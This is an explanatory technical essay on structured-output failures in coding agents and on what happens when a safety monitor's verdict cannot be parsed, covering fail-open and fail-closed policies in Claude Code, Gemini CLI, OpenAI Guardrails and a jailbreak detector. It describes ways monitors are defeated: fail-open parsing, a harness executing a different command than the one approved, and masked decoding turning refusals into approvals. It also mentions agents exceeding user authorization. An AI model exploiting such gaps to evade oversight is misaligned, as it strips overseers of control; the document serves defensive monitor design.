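Trials usually test one format at a time on short tasks. In a working agent, the model must also follow a long history, write real programs and use a harness it may not have been trained on. Several developers have published reports of failures in such systems, and others have looked for formats in which code needs little or no escaping.

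### Failures in working systems

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, used a language model to improve agent harnesses by reading failed runs and editing the harness code. One of these harnesses was Terminus-2, which expects replies in JSON and types the contents of a `keystrokes` field into a terminal. In one task, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to write a compact C program that runs GPT-2, an early language model. It put the C code into the field without escaping the quotation marks:

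```
"keystrokes": "...FILE *f = fopen("model.bin", "rb");..."
```

The JSON parser failed and the harness rejected the command, even though the code needed only one layer of escaping. The agent was capable, scoring 87.6% on the benchmark's held-out tasks with the unmodified harness.

After a command is rejected, an agent may mistakenly declare its task complete even though its last commands never ran. The optimizing model therefore added a check that rejects a claim of completion if the previous reply did not parse or no command ran. On one task where the agent had stopped after failed commands, this check and two later edits to it raised successes from one in five attempts to five in five.

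Small models often fail by adding text around the JSON. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes building an Android word game that runs its language model on the phone. In early tests, most replies came inside a Markdown fence, and roughly 20% to 30% still did after the prompt forbade fences. The smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, also translated field names into the puzzle's language. Oliveira ended up with a five-step parser, but reducing the requested output helped more. The first version requested seven fields, while the last requests three hints for a word the app has already chosen.

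Nested objects can go wrong even when every bracket matches. Moores, in *Benchmarking LLM Structured Outputs*, tested six models on eight small schemas, one of them a chain of objects seven levels deep. On that schema, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned the wrong type in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 7 of 20. Cut down to two levels, the output looked like this:

```
{"level1": "{\"name\": \"system\", \"child\": {\"name\": \"ingest_pipeline\"}}"}
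```

The schema requires an object in `level1`, but the field holds a string containing the object's JSON text. The output parses, and according to Moores, Anthropic's client library does not check it against the schema, so the application will miss the error unless it validates the result itself. Both Claude models handled a three-level schema, and two Gemini models each returned the seven-level chain correctly in all five runs.

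Moores attributes the extra quotation marks to the model, but the service may also contribute. In *Better Models*, Ronacher (2026) infers from leaked fragments that Claude models write each tool argument between XML-like tags, with simple strings as plain text and lists of objects as JSON. If single objects are also written as JSON, the service has to decode them before returning the call. The application would receive a string if the model had put the object in quotation marks, or if the JSON contained a stray brace and the service returned the undecoded text. Only the model's raw output would show which happened. Nesting depth alone is a less likely cause, since the older Claude Sonnet 4 rarely failed on the deeply nested documents in DeepJSONEval.

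Ronacher's own report concerns Pi, an open-source coding agent whose edit tool takes a list of edits, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added nonexistent fields, such as `requireUnique` or `matchCase`, and Pi rejected the calls. Earlier Claude models did not do this. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new texts were correct to the byte. The models had escaped several hundred tokens of code correctly, then made a mistake immediately afterwards, when they had to either close the object or start another field.

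Ronacher suspects that training caused this. Claude Code silently drops unknown fields, accepts alternative names for others and repairs broken Unicode escapes, so a model trained with such a harness would lose no reward for these mistakes. His explanation fits the evidence but is still a guess, because Anthropic has not published how it trains the models. In Ronacher's runs, the fault disappeared with Anthropic's strict mode, which apparently uses constrained decoding.

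These reports can show that a failure occurs, and good ones include the exact text that caused it. They don't give a general failure rate, because developers write about failures and seldom count successful calls. Ronacher saw about 20% of calls fail when continuing one user's session, and none with a fresh prompt. Moores's 100% comes from a single schema, and Oliveira's percentages come from five days of work on one app. Yang and colleagues' count is a better guide to frequency because it covers ordinary Windows calls. In that count, models rarely made syntax errors of their own.

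### Code in Markdown and code in JSON

The project behind Aider, an open-source terminal coding agent, has compared output formats since OpenAI introduced function calls. Its *GPT code editing benchmarks* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 133 Python exercises. Every model did best when it returned the whole file in an ordinary Markdown code block, and worse when it returned the file through a function call. GPT-3.5 often put an entire Python file where the JSON arguments belonged.

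Aider repeated the comparison in August 2024 with four newer models. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, gives the share of exercises solved, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Code in Markdown | Code in JSON | Code in JSON, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 | 60.6% | 51.1% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 60.0% | 59.6% | not tested |
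| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 60.8% | 57.6% | 56.9% |

Putting code in JSON lowered scores by between 0.4 and 9.5 points. Enforcing the schema did not help, since it does not constrain the code inside the string. These scores do not show how much of the loss came from escaping errors rather than worse programming. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a later Aider benchmark also records how often a model keeps to the required format, which makes the two causes easier to separate.

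The gap has probably narrowed, since the 2026 models in QuoteBench showed no significant loss from tool calls. However, QuoteBench's tasks required only a single Bash command, while Aider's required a whole program.

### Describing a change instead of a whole file

Returning a whole file for a small change is slow and expensive, so most coding agents ask the model to describe the change. If the harness accepts the description as plain text, the model does not have to escape it for JSON. But the format then needs its own delimiters and a way to show where the change belongs in the file.

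A search-and-replace edit gives the old text and then the new text. One of Aider's formats separates them with a row of seven equals signs. In reStructuredText, a documentation format, the same row appears under any seven-letter heading, such as "Install", and a parser that doesn't account for this would split the edit there. The old text also has to match exactly one place in the file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested this requirement with 97 edits that software, not a model, derived from known correct answers. Eleven of the search-and-replace edits failed because the old text occurred more than once, while diffs with line numbers never failed.

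Models are much worse than software at writing line numbers. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different formats and averaged its scores on five sets of editing problems:

| Format | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Whole file | 57.1% |
| Diff that gives line numbers | 33.2% |
| Diff that quotes at least three surrounding lines | 54.4% |
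| Rewritten functions, or the whole file if that is shorter | 58.0% |

With the last format, the model matched whole-file accuracy and cut both time and cost by more than 30% on long files.

In a unified diff, the format that the version-control program Git uses to show changes, each line of code starts with a space, a plus sign or a minus sign. This prefix distinguishes code from delimiters, so nothing needs escaping. However, a model can omit the prefix, and Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo less lazy* lists missing plus signs among GPT-4's common errors. Aider removed the line numbers and applied the diffs leniently. When it turned the leniency off, editing errors increased ninefold.

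With this format, GPT-4 Turbo scored 61% on 89 refactoring tasks, up from 20% with search-and-replace. Aider presents the format as a way to stop the model from writing comments such as "add logic here" in place of code. But the number of tasks with such comments fell only from 12 to 4, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

Familiarity with a format also matters. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026), by the security researcher Can Bölük, tested 16 models on fixing 180 small bugs in files from React, a web library. When the models used the patch format from OpenAI's Codex, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed to apply. Bölük also tried a format in which each line of the file has a short tag, so that the model can refer to a line without copying it. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of tasks with patches and 68.3% with tagged lines.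 Bölük designed the tagged format and chose simple, mechanical bugs, but the failed patches are still good evidence that a model can find a fix and fail to write it in the required format.

### Raw text and tagged arguments

OpenAI offers custom tools, which take an arbitrary string instead of JSON arguments. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers, cites Codex's patch tool as an example. Microsoft's *Unlocking GPT-5’s Freeform Tool Calling* (2025) describes using them for Python scripts, database queries and configuration files. A developer can also attach a grammar, which OpenAI enforces with llguidance. The grammar constrains the language inside the string, which a JSON schema leaves almost unconstrained. OpenAI advises keeping these grammars simple, because the service may reject complex ones and the model may produce long, repetitive text under them.

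Raw text still needs a marker to show where it ends. A model's developers can reserve a special token for this purpose. *LLMON* (2026) explains that the tokenizer treats such a token as a single unit that it cannot split or merge. If the software looks for that token, it won't mistake the same characters spelled out in ordinary tokens in a file for the end marker. This protection is lost if the software converts the output to characters before searching for the marker, because the two are then identical.

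Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University present their open model GLM-4.5 in *GLM-4.5* (2025). According to a summary of that report, *GLM 4.5*, the developers put tool-call arguments between XML-like tags instead of in JSON strings so that code would need less escaping.

The difference is easy to see on a line of Python that Aider uses as an example. As a JSON payload, it reads:

```
{"path": "note.py", "content": "print(\"On Windows use \\\"C:\\\\\\\"\")\n"}
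```

With invented tags, it reads:

```
<write_file>
<path>note.py</path>
<content>
print("On Windows use \"C:\\\"")
</content>
</write_file>
```

The four backslashes in the second version belong to the Python code. The JSON version has thirteen. But the tagged format needs a rule about line breaks next to the tags, or the file might start with an empty line.

Tags don't reduce escaping if the text between them is JSON. The Qwen3 models put JSON between their tags, according to *从近期开源模型看工具调用格式的分化*, a Chinese survey of tool-call formats, so code in their arguments needs as much escaping as it would without the tags. If Ronacher is right about Claude, the same code would need no escaping as a simple argument but full JSON escaping inside Pi's list of edits. That would be a reason to design tools with flat arguments.

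Real XML also requires escaping. *GhostShell* (2025), a system that runs function calls while the model is still writing them, uses XML and includes codes for reserved characters. The character `<`, common in C, becomes `&lt;`, and a second layer of escaping turns that into `&amp;lt;`. Each further layer adds four characters, so the output grows more slowly than with backslashes, which double at each layer, but the model still has to do the same kind of work.

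Without escapes, tags can collide with content. Atom, a format for news feeds, has a tag of its own called `content`, so an agent that edits a feed might write:

```
<content>
<entry><content>Hello</content></entry>
</content>
```

A parser that stops at the first closing tag saves `<entry><content>Hello` and may report success. A parser that looks for the last closing tag handles this example but merges two calls in the same reply.

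### Lengths, files and wrapping by software

A length prefix removes the closing delimiter altogether. The sender states how many characters follow, and the parser reads exactly that many, whatever they are. The batch-file line from earlier, with its final newline, would be:

```
13:cd "C:\temp"
```

Programs often exchange data like this, but a model would have to know the length before writing the text. In Oliveira's early tests, 30% to 50% of the words that small models generated had the wrong number of letters. Larger models count better, but a program can run to thousands of characters, and a count that is off by one either cuts off the last character or includes the next delimiter. It is safer for software to count the characters after the model has written the text.

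Putting the text in a file also works, as it did with temporary scripts for shell commands, but the tool that creates the file should accept the text directly. In another Terminus-2 run, the agent tried to create a file by putting a whole R program into one shell command of about 22.8 kilobytes. The terminal connection allowed only about 16 kilobytes, so the command never ran.

The most general approach is to have the model write plain code and then have software wrap it. Aider's whole-file format does this with a file name and a fenced block. A serializer can then add any escapes the next program needs. The fence is still a risk when the file contains Markdown, as the LatentMD results showed. A harness could instead choose a random end marker for each request, like the one in Anthropic's sample code for Bash, and include it in the prompt.

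### Repairing a broken reply

When a model has already written invalid JSON, a harness can try to repair it. The Terminus-2 parser could already remove surrounding text and add missing closing braces, but neither helps with this shortened version of the GPT-2 command:

```
{"keystrokes": "FILE *f = fopen("model.bin", "rb");", "duration": 1}
```

The optimizing model added a step that runs only after normal parsing fails. This step looks for the quotation mark that really ends each field by checking what follows it. The quotation mark that ends `keystrokes` is followed by either the `duration` field or a closing brace.

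| Quotation mark | What follows it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| before `model.bin` | the letter m | content |
| after `model.bin` | a comma and `"rb"` | content |
| before `rb` | the letter r | content |
| after `rb` | a closing parenthesis | content |
| after the semicolon | a comma and `"duration"` | end of the field |

The second row shows why a comma alone is not enough. The repair then escapes the first four marks, and the reply parses:

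```
{"keystrokes": "FILE *f = fopen(\"model.bin\", \"rb\");", "duration": 1}
```

Yu and colleagues report no success rate for this repair, and according to their records, a separate change to the prompt fixed the GPT-2 task. They note that such repairs depend on the model, since different models make different mistakes.

A repair can also turn a parse failure into silent corruption. Suppose the model wants to type this line of C:

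```
puts("C:\\temp");
```

It copies the line into the field without any escaping:

```
{"keystrokes": "puts("C:\\temp");", "duration": 1}
```

The repair finds the correct end of the field and escapes the two inner quotation marks. The JSON parser then reads the two backslashes as one and delivers `puts("C:\temp");`. This is valid C, but it prints `C:`, a tab and `emp`. Doubling the backslashes as well would fix this case. But another model might have escaped its backslashes correctly and left only the quotation marks unescaped, and its reply would need the original repair. The two replies can be identical, so a parser can't determine from the text alone whether the backslashes still need escaping.

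A repair can also end a field too early. Take a command that adds a closing brace to a configuration file:

```
{"keystrokes": "echo "}" >> config.json", "duration": 1}
```

The quotation mark after `echo` is followed by a closing brace, so a repair that accepts the first quotation mark that fits would end the field there. The older step would then discard the rest as surrounding text. If the duration is optional and the harness runs each field as a complete command, it would run a bare `echo`, which prints an empty line and reports success, and the configuration file would still lack its brace. Choosing the last mark that fits would avoid this but would merge two commands in the same reply into one.

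Oliveira's parser has a similar weakness. When the model translates the field names, the parser ignores them and guesses from the values, so that a list becomes the hints and the first short string becomes the answer. An early version of the game also asked for a category. In Portuguese, a reply might be:

```
{"categoria": "fruta", "palavra": "manga", "dicas": ["É tropical", "É doce"]}
```

The category comes first here, so the player would have to guess "fruta" (fruit) from hints about a mango. Both words have five letters, so a word-length check would not detect the error.

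A repair is safer when the schema allows only one reading. If a field must be an object and contains a string that decodes to a suitable object, as in Moores's test, decoding it is reasonable. If the field may hold either an object or a string, the harness cannot determine whether the string was intended as an object or as the text of a JSON file. Returning the parse error to the model requires another call, but the model can then specify which was intended.

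## What a monitor does when its verdict cannot be read

When a harness cannot read a monitor's verdict, it has to allow or block the waiting action without knowing what the monitor decided. An unreadable tool call doesn't force this choice, because nothing runs until the agent tries again.

### Where syntax enters the check

When the monitor is a language model, the harness puts the agent's proposed action into a prompt, and a parser reads the verdict that the monitor writes. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder called `old logs`:

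```
rm -r "old logs"
```

The user asked only for a list of old files, so the monitor objects:

```
{"block": true, "quote": "rm -r "old logs""}
```

The decision is right, but the unescaped quotation marks make the verdict a parse failure.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a similar format. It checks a model's written reasoning step by step and interrupts the model at the first error. Its verdict is a JSON object with five fields: whether there is an error, its type, a confidence score, an exact quote of the faulty text and an explanation. If the monitor finds no error, it leaves the quote and explanation empty, so the text most likely to need escaping appears only in verdicts that report an error. Escaping is easier because the monitor also receives its input as JSON, so characters that it copies exactly as they appear are already escaped.

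A verdict can also be unreadable for reasons unrelated to the action. In *CrewAI Guardrails output issue*, a forum post about a toolkit for building agents, the reply contained `"valid": true` but did not parse because more text followed the JSON object.

### Failing open and failing closed

A harness fails open if it lets an action proceed when the check itself fails, and fails closed if it blocks the action. Let *r* be the share of dangerous actions that a monitor catches when its verdicts are readable, and let *u* be the share of its verdicts on dangerous actions that the harness cannot read. If verdicts become unreadable at random, the harness stops these shares of dangerous actions:

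- failing open: *r*(1 − *u*)
- failing closed: *u* + *r*(1 − *u*)

With *r* = 0.90 and *u* = 0.20, a monitor stops 72% if it fails open and 92% if it fails closed.

Failing closed does better than the monitor's own 90% because it also blocks some actions that the monitor would have wrongly allowed. This isn't evidence that the monitor is good, because if every verdict were unreadable, failing closed would block every action, dangerous or harmless.

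A monitor that fails closed, blocking any action whose verdict is unreadable, therefore blocks more harmless actions. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions when its verdicts are readable, and 2% of its verdicts on harmless actions are unreadable. It then blocks 0.02 + 0.004 × 0.98, or about 2.4%, of harmless actions.

| | Dangerous actions stopped | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
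| All verdicts readable | 90% | 0.4% |
| Failing open | 72% | 0.4% |
| Failing closed | 92% | 2.4% |

Over 200 harmless actions, that is about five wrong blocks instead of one.

These figures change if verdicts do not become unreadable at random. With a format like Wang and colleagues', an escaping error can only spoil a verdict that reports a problem. If a fifth of those verdicts are unreadable and all the others are readable, failing open still stops only 72% of dangerous actions. Failing closed stops 90% and adds no wrong blocks, because every unreadable verdict would have blocked the action anyway.

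The two policies also differ in how soon anyone notices a fault. Suppose a monitor wraps every verdict in a Markdown fence, as GPT-4o did with its answers in Galeone and colleagues' trial, and the parser rejects them all. If the harness fails closed, no checked action runs and a developer notices within minutes. The fault can go unnoticed if the harness fails open, because everything runs as usual without a working monitor.

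The best argument for failing open is that people switch off checks that interrupt them too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, started in a mode that skips permission prompts. In the example above, failing closed would stop fewer dangerous actions than failing open if it led people to switch off the monitor for more than about 22% of those actions. Stopping can also do harm, for instance halfway through moving a database. But wrongly blocking an action that nobody can undo usually does far less harm than wrongly approving it.

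### Systems that fail open

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, has an optional policy enforcer that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model must choose whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. According to *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent software handles model replies, the enforcer allows the call if the reply is empty or does not parse, or if the request fails. The enforcer's code can finish in six ways, and five of them approve the call. A denial is possible only when the model's reply has parsed successfully.

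Gemini CLI also has two later guards that fail closed when a checker raises an error, but they never act on these failures because the enforcer has already turned each one into an ordinary approval. A fail-closed guard only works if the code before it passes failures on. The problem also occurs in other products. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* attributes 44% of the cases it classes as conflicting verdicts to fail-open handling.

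OpenAI Guardrails is a library that adds safety checks to an application's model calls. In its version for agents, a check for prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) runs before and after each tool call. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check fails to execute, the library by default continues and reports that the check found nothing. This default fails open, although OpenAI calls it "Fail-Safe Mode". A strict setting instead raises an exception, which stops the request unless the application catches the exception and continues.

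The guide gives an invalid model name as its example of a failure but does not say whether a malformed verdict also counts. A developer who relies on the library would have to test this, for instance by replacing the checking model with a program that returns broken JSON.

*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The detector splits a text into segments, and a model labels each one malicious or safe. The code tries to read each reply as JSON and then as a Python dictionary. If neither works, it fails open by recording the label SAFE, a confidence of 0 and the explanation "Segment classified as SAFE." A further step replaces phrases about parse failures in the explanations.

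The detector flags a text if it judges any segment malicious. This rule is cautious when every verdict is readable, but if the only malicious segment gets an unreadable verdict, the text passes unless one of a few fixed rules catches it. The failure doesn't show in the confidence score, which is 0 for every text with no segment judged malicious. A harmless text and a text with no readable verdicts therefore get the same overall label and score. In tests on 400 attack prompts, the detector caught 92.5% to 98.0%, depending on the model it used. Shavit does not separate misses caused by wrong verdicts from misses caused by unreadable ones.

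### How Claude Code's auto mode fails closed

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that Claude Code denies an action if it cannot parse the classifier's response. An early 2026 version of the error message, given in Anthropic's *Error reference*, says that auto mode could not evaluate the action and is "blocking it for safety".

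Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is told to err on the side of blocking and gives a one-token answer without reasoning. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and writes out its reasoning. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized.

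Anthropic's documentation does not specify what happens to an unreadable reply at each stage. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, by finisky, describes this from the source code. The verdict is a yes or no between two tags, such as `<block>no</block>`. An unreadable first reply sends the action to the second stage, and an unreadable second reply blocks it. The first reply may use up to 64 tokens and the second up to 4,096.

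If this account is right, failing closed also blocks far fewer harmless actions with two stages than with one. Suppose each stage independently returns an unreadable reply to 2% of harmless actions. About 10% of harmless actions reach the second stage, either because the first flagged them or because its reply was unreadable. The second stage's reply is unreadable for 2% of those, or 0.2% of all harmless actions. In total, about 0.6% of harmless actions would be wrongly blocked, compared with 2.4% for the single check above.

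### When the monitor judges a different command

A readable verdict offers no protection if the monitor judged one command and the computer runs another. Suppose the user does want to delete `old logs`, so the monitor approves the command. The harness then pastes it into an outer command without escaping it:

```
bash -c "rm -r "old logs""
```

The outer shell joins `"rm -r "` and `old` into one argument, and the inner shell runs `rm -r old`. If a folder called `old` exists, the command deletes that folder instead and reports no error. The monitor's verdict was correct for the text it received. ShellCheck missed many of QuoteBench's failures for the same reason.

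A verdict on a piece of text applies to the resulting action only if every later step preserves the text's meaning. Parsing once removes the problem. The harness turns the agent's reply into an object in memory, gets a verdict on that object, and hands the same object to the code that carries out the action. For the deletion, it might contain:

```
{"tool": "delete_folder", "path": "old logs"}
```

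The tool passes the path directly to the operating system, so no later parser can split it at the space. A language model monitor needs text to read, but a serializer can produce a text copy of the object that is never executed. If the harness instead wrote the object out as text and reparsed it before acting, that parse could again change what the monitor had approved.

An example in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) comes close to this design. An agent handles computer incidents, and a JSON schema limits its output to one of the currently permitted actions and a note. The monitor is a conventional program that checks conditions such as whether someone has approved the action. It uses facts from the application and does not receive the agent's note. In four runs with a small Llama model, a missing approval and an expired one each blocked the repair step, and the monitor never failed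 or timed out. These runs show that the design can work, but four are too few to measure its reliability.

Shell commands are harder to handle this way. A harness can sometimes start a program directly with a list of arguments, as OpenHands does, but pipes and loops need a shell. Bash then parses the command after the check, so the monitor has to predict how Bash will parse it. The monitor should at least see the exact string that Bash will receive.

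Claude Code refuses to guess in some cases where this prediction is difficult. By default, it blocks a forced recursive deletion if the target is a variable whose value does not appear anywhere in the conversation that the classifier sees. Anthropic says that the block clears when Claude writes out the actual path. In a mode that automatically approves file edits, Claude Code still asks the user about this PowerShell command:

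```
Set-Content .\notes.txt "It's done"
```

The apostrophe makes the argument mean different things with and without its quotation marks, so the program can't determine what PowerShell will do. Passing the text through a named parameter avoids the prompt.

An action can also change after its review. Claude Code lets users install hooks, scripts that run at set points and can alter a tool call. If a hook changes a call after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code denies the call because the changed version has not been reviewed. Anthropic says the denial does not mean the action was judged unsafe, and Claude can issue the call again for a new review.

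### Short and constrained verdicts

A harness needs only one word from the monitor to decide on an action. A verdict such as `allow` or `block` contains no characters that need escaping, and the harness already has the command, so it can quote the command in its records without the monitor's help. If developers want an explanation, the monitor can write it as ordinary text outside the verdict, where a stray quotation mark won't make the verdict unreadable.

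Reasoning before giving a verdict can improve the verdict, as the lower false-block rate of auto mode's second stage suggests, but a token limit may then cut off the reply before the verdict. Auto mode avoids most of this risk because most actions need only the short first reply.

The verdict words should also be hard to misread. In Wang and colleagues' format, True means the monitor found an error, but in the documentation for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for such checks, one function returns True if the content is safe. A developer who confuses the two conventions would allow content that should be blocked, and no parser would report an error. The words "allow" and "block" make this mistake less likely.

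Constrained decoding can force the monitor to choose one of the permitted words, so the verdict always parses. But it may also hide that the monitor had not reached a verdict. Suppose the monitor is about to refuse the task, and its next-token probabilities are 97% for "I", 2% for `allow` and 1% for `block`. A mask that permits only the two verdicts raises `allow` to 67%, so about two times in three the harness receives an approval instead of a refusal.

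*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) uses a check that would detect this. The study reads verdicts from a guard model's scores for the words "safe" and "unsafe", without generating any text. It also adds the probabilities of the two labels and treats a total well below one as a format failure. This total is the *Z* used earlier for masking. In the example it is only 3%, so the harness should treat the verdict as unreadable.

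The researchers added this check after making a mistake. One guard writes two line breaks before its verdict, but they had read the scores at the first token, where neither label had appreciable probability. As a result, they measured a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

A constrained format can also include an option, such as Gemini CLI's "ask the user", for cases the monitor cannot decide. A monitor that would otherwise refuse or hedge then has a valid way to reply.

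### Retries and human reviewers

Retrying the check reduces the main drawback of either policy if failures are random. With a 20% failure rate, 4% of dangerous actions lack a readable verdict after one retry. Failing open then stops 86.4% of dangerous actions, up from 72%, and failing closed stops 90.4%. The failure rate on harmless actions falls from 2% to 0.04%, so failing closed wrongly blocks about 0.44% of them, down from 2.4%.

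As with other structured output, retries help much less with errors that repeat, such as when a monitor misquotes the same command each time. If 10% of dangerous actions always produce an unreadable verdict, a harness that fails open stops at most 81% of dangerous actions, however many times it retries.

Anthropic says, without giving figures, that retrying usually works when the classifier's reply does not parse, which suggests that most of these failures are random. Retrying does not help when a separate safety filter has refused the classifier's request because of earlier text in the conversation, since that text will trigger the filter again. It also does not help when the conversation is too long for the classifier. In an interactive session, Claude Code then asks the user to decide or shortens the conversation.

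Retries also need a limit. When Anthropic's server reviews the actions, the agent's turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict. The documentation for Conductor, a program for running automated workflows, gives an example that allows only one repair after an answer fails a check. It warns that endless repair wastes tokens and may eventually produce an answer that "merely evades the judge". Repeatedly rewriting an action could have the same effect, so after an unreadable verdict a harness should first repeat the check on the same action instead of asking the agent to rewrite it.

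How much protection asking a person provides depends on how carefully that person reads. If reviewers catch a share *h* of the dangerous actions sent to them, the total share caught is *r*(1 − *u*) + *hu*. A study commissioned by Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, once in each session, replaced the command in a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. With *h* = 0.136, falling back to a person stops 74.7% of dangerous actions in the running example, barely more than failing open.

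The testers did worse in long sessions, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A rare prompt that explains why the monitor failed might get more attention than one in a long series. Anthropic's usage data offer some support, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. But the company was testing its own product, and nobody in the study saw a prompt about a failed check.

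Not every agent can ask a person. In a run without a user present, Claude Code may have no prompt to show, so the action does not run and Claude continues with other work. For actions that are never acceptable, a fixed rule is more reliable than either fallback. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, Claude Code applies deny rules before it consults the classifier, so they work even if the classifier returns nothing readable, though they still depend on recognizing the command correctly.

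### Counting unreadable verdicts

A developer can estimate *u* only if the software records an unreadable verdict as a separate outcome. Conductor's example ends each type of rejection with its own error code. In Claude Code, an action that the classifier could not judge appears with a note that the check had no usable answer. It doesn't appear in the list of recently denied actions, so a count of failures from that list alone would be too low. Shavit's detector records parse failures as ordinary SAFE verdicts, so a developer can't count them from its final results.

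The count of unreadable verdicts should separate harmless actions from dangerous ones where possible, and plain commands from heavily escaped ones, because the failure rate can be low overall but high for a small group. Showing that failures are rare also takes many checks. A monitor that returns 300 readable verdicts in a row could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as 1%.

*BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark of systems that supervise language models, counts refusals, truncated replies and unparseable replies separately. On its content-moderation prompts, 32 of 47 configurations returned a label every time. The benchmark excludes responses without a verdict from its scores, so its detection rates correspond to *r*, not to the share that a fail-open system would catch. Moderation prompts also contain far fewer quotation marks and backslashes than shell commands.

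No published study appears to measure how often monitors return unreadable verdicts on heavily escaped actions. A researcher could test this with QuoteBench's stored commands by showing each one to the same monitor three times, asking once for a one-word verdict, once for a JSON verdict without a quote, and once for a JSON verdict that quotes the command. The difference in the number of unreadable verdicts between the two JSON formats would show how many the quote causes.

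## Unreadable verdicts in safety evaluations

In a safety evaluation, a judge (a model that scores outputs) labels stored outputs, and the researchers publish the share labeled unsafe. An unreadable verdict does no immediate harm here because, unlike with a monitor, no pending action depends on it. But the researchers still have to decide how to count it, and their choice can change the published rate considerably.

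### One set of verdicts, three rates

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 outputs. It calls 60 unsafe and 840 safe, and the other 100 verdicts do not parse. The unsafe rate is 6% if the researchers count the unreadable verdicts as safe, 6.7% (60 of 900) if they drop them, and 16% if they count them as unsafe. Which figure is right depends on how many of those 100 outputs a readable verdict would have called unsafe:

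| Unsafe outputs among the 100 | Actual unsafe rate | Treatment that gives this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | count as safe |
| about 7 | 6.7% | drop |
| 40 | 10% | none of the three |
| 100 | 16% | count as unsafe |

The rates of 6% and 16% are lower and upper bounds. The gap between such bounds always equals the share of unreadable verdicts, here 10 percentage points. The bounds account for unreadable verdicts but not for wrong verdicts or chance variation, which add further uncertainty.

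How unreadable verdicts are counted can also change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a second model has 90 unsafe outputs and no unreadable verdicts, for a rate of 9%. The first model looks safer if its unreadable verdicts are counted as safe (6%) or excluded (6.7%), but much less safe if they are counted as unsafe (16%).

### When dropping them is sound

Let θ be the actual unsafe rate, *a* the unreadable share among unsafe outputs and *b* the unreadable share among safe ones. After dropping, the researchers report

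θ(1 − *a*) / [θ(1 − *a*) + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)].

For any θ between 0 and 1, this equals θ only if *a* = *b*, that is, if unreadability is unrelated to the true answer. In the third row of the table, 40 of the 100 unsafe outputs have unreadable verdicts (*a* = 40%), compared with 60 of the 900 safe ones (*b* = 6.7%). Dropping these verdicts therefore removes unsafe outputs at six times the rate of safe ones, and the reported rate of unsafe outputs is 6.7% instead of 10%. Having to quote the offending text could easily produce this pattern, as it could with a monitor.

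Unreadability may also depend on another factor related to safety, such as language. Suppose 5% of 500 English outputs and 15% of 500 Dutch outputs are unsafe, which is 10% overall. If the judge returns readable verdicts on all the English outputs but only a random fifth of the Dutch ones, dropping the unreadable verdicts leaves 40 unsafe outputs out of 600, or 6.7% again. Averaging the separate rates for the two languages gives the correct 10%.

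Refusals by the judge raise the same problem, and there is a measured case of how large the effect can be. Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, present a system that screens plans for editing genomes, and they also tested whether language models could do part of that screening. The models had to allow, flag or refuse 844 protein sequences, of which 482 were stand-ins for toxins and 362 were harmless controls. Two of the three models often declined to answer at all. Their counts give these detection rates for the toxin stand-ins:

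| Model | Declined to answer | Detected, if these count as "allow" | Detected, if dropped | Detected, if these count as hazard calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 368 of 482 | 6.6% | 28.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 399 of 482 | 0.4% | 2.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 482 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus declined 76% of the toxin stand-ins but only 7% of the controls, so dropping its refusals discards useful information. Counting them as hazard calls keeps that information but credits the model with identifying sequences it may never have analyzed. For Sonnet, counting refusals this way raises the share of controls wrongly flagged from zero to 37.6%.

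### How often judges' replies cannot be read

Failures are rare when a judge has to write very little. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers disliked an answer, change the scores that judges give. Seven judges had to reply with a whole number from 1 to 10. The share of replies without a usable score ranged from 0.9% for GPT-4.1 to 2.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some judges wrote "high" or "7–8", some gave a number outside the scale, and some reached the 16-token limit before giving a score.

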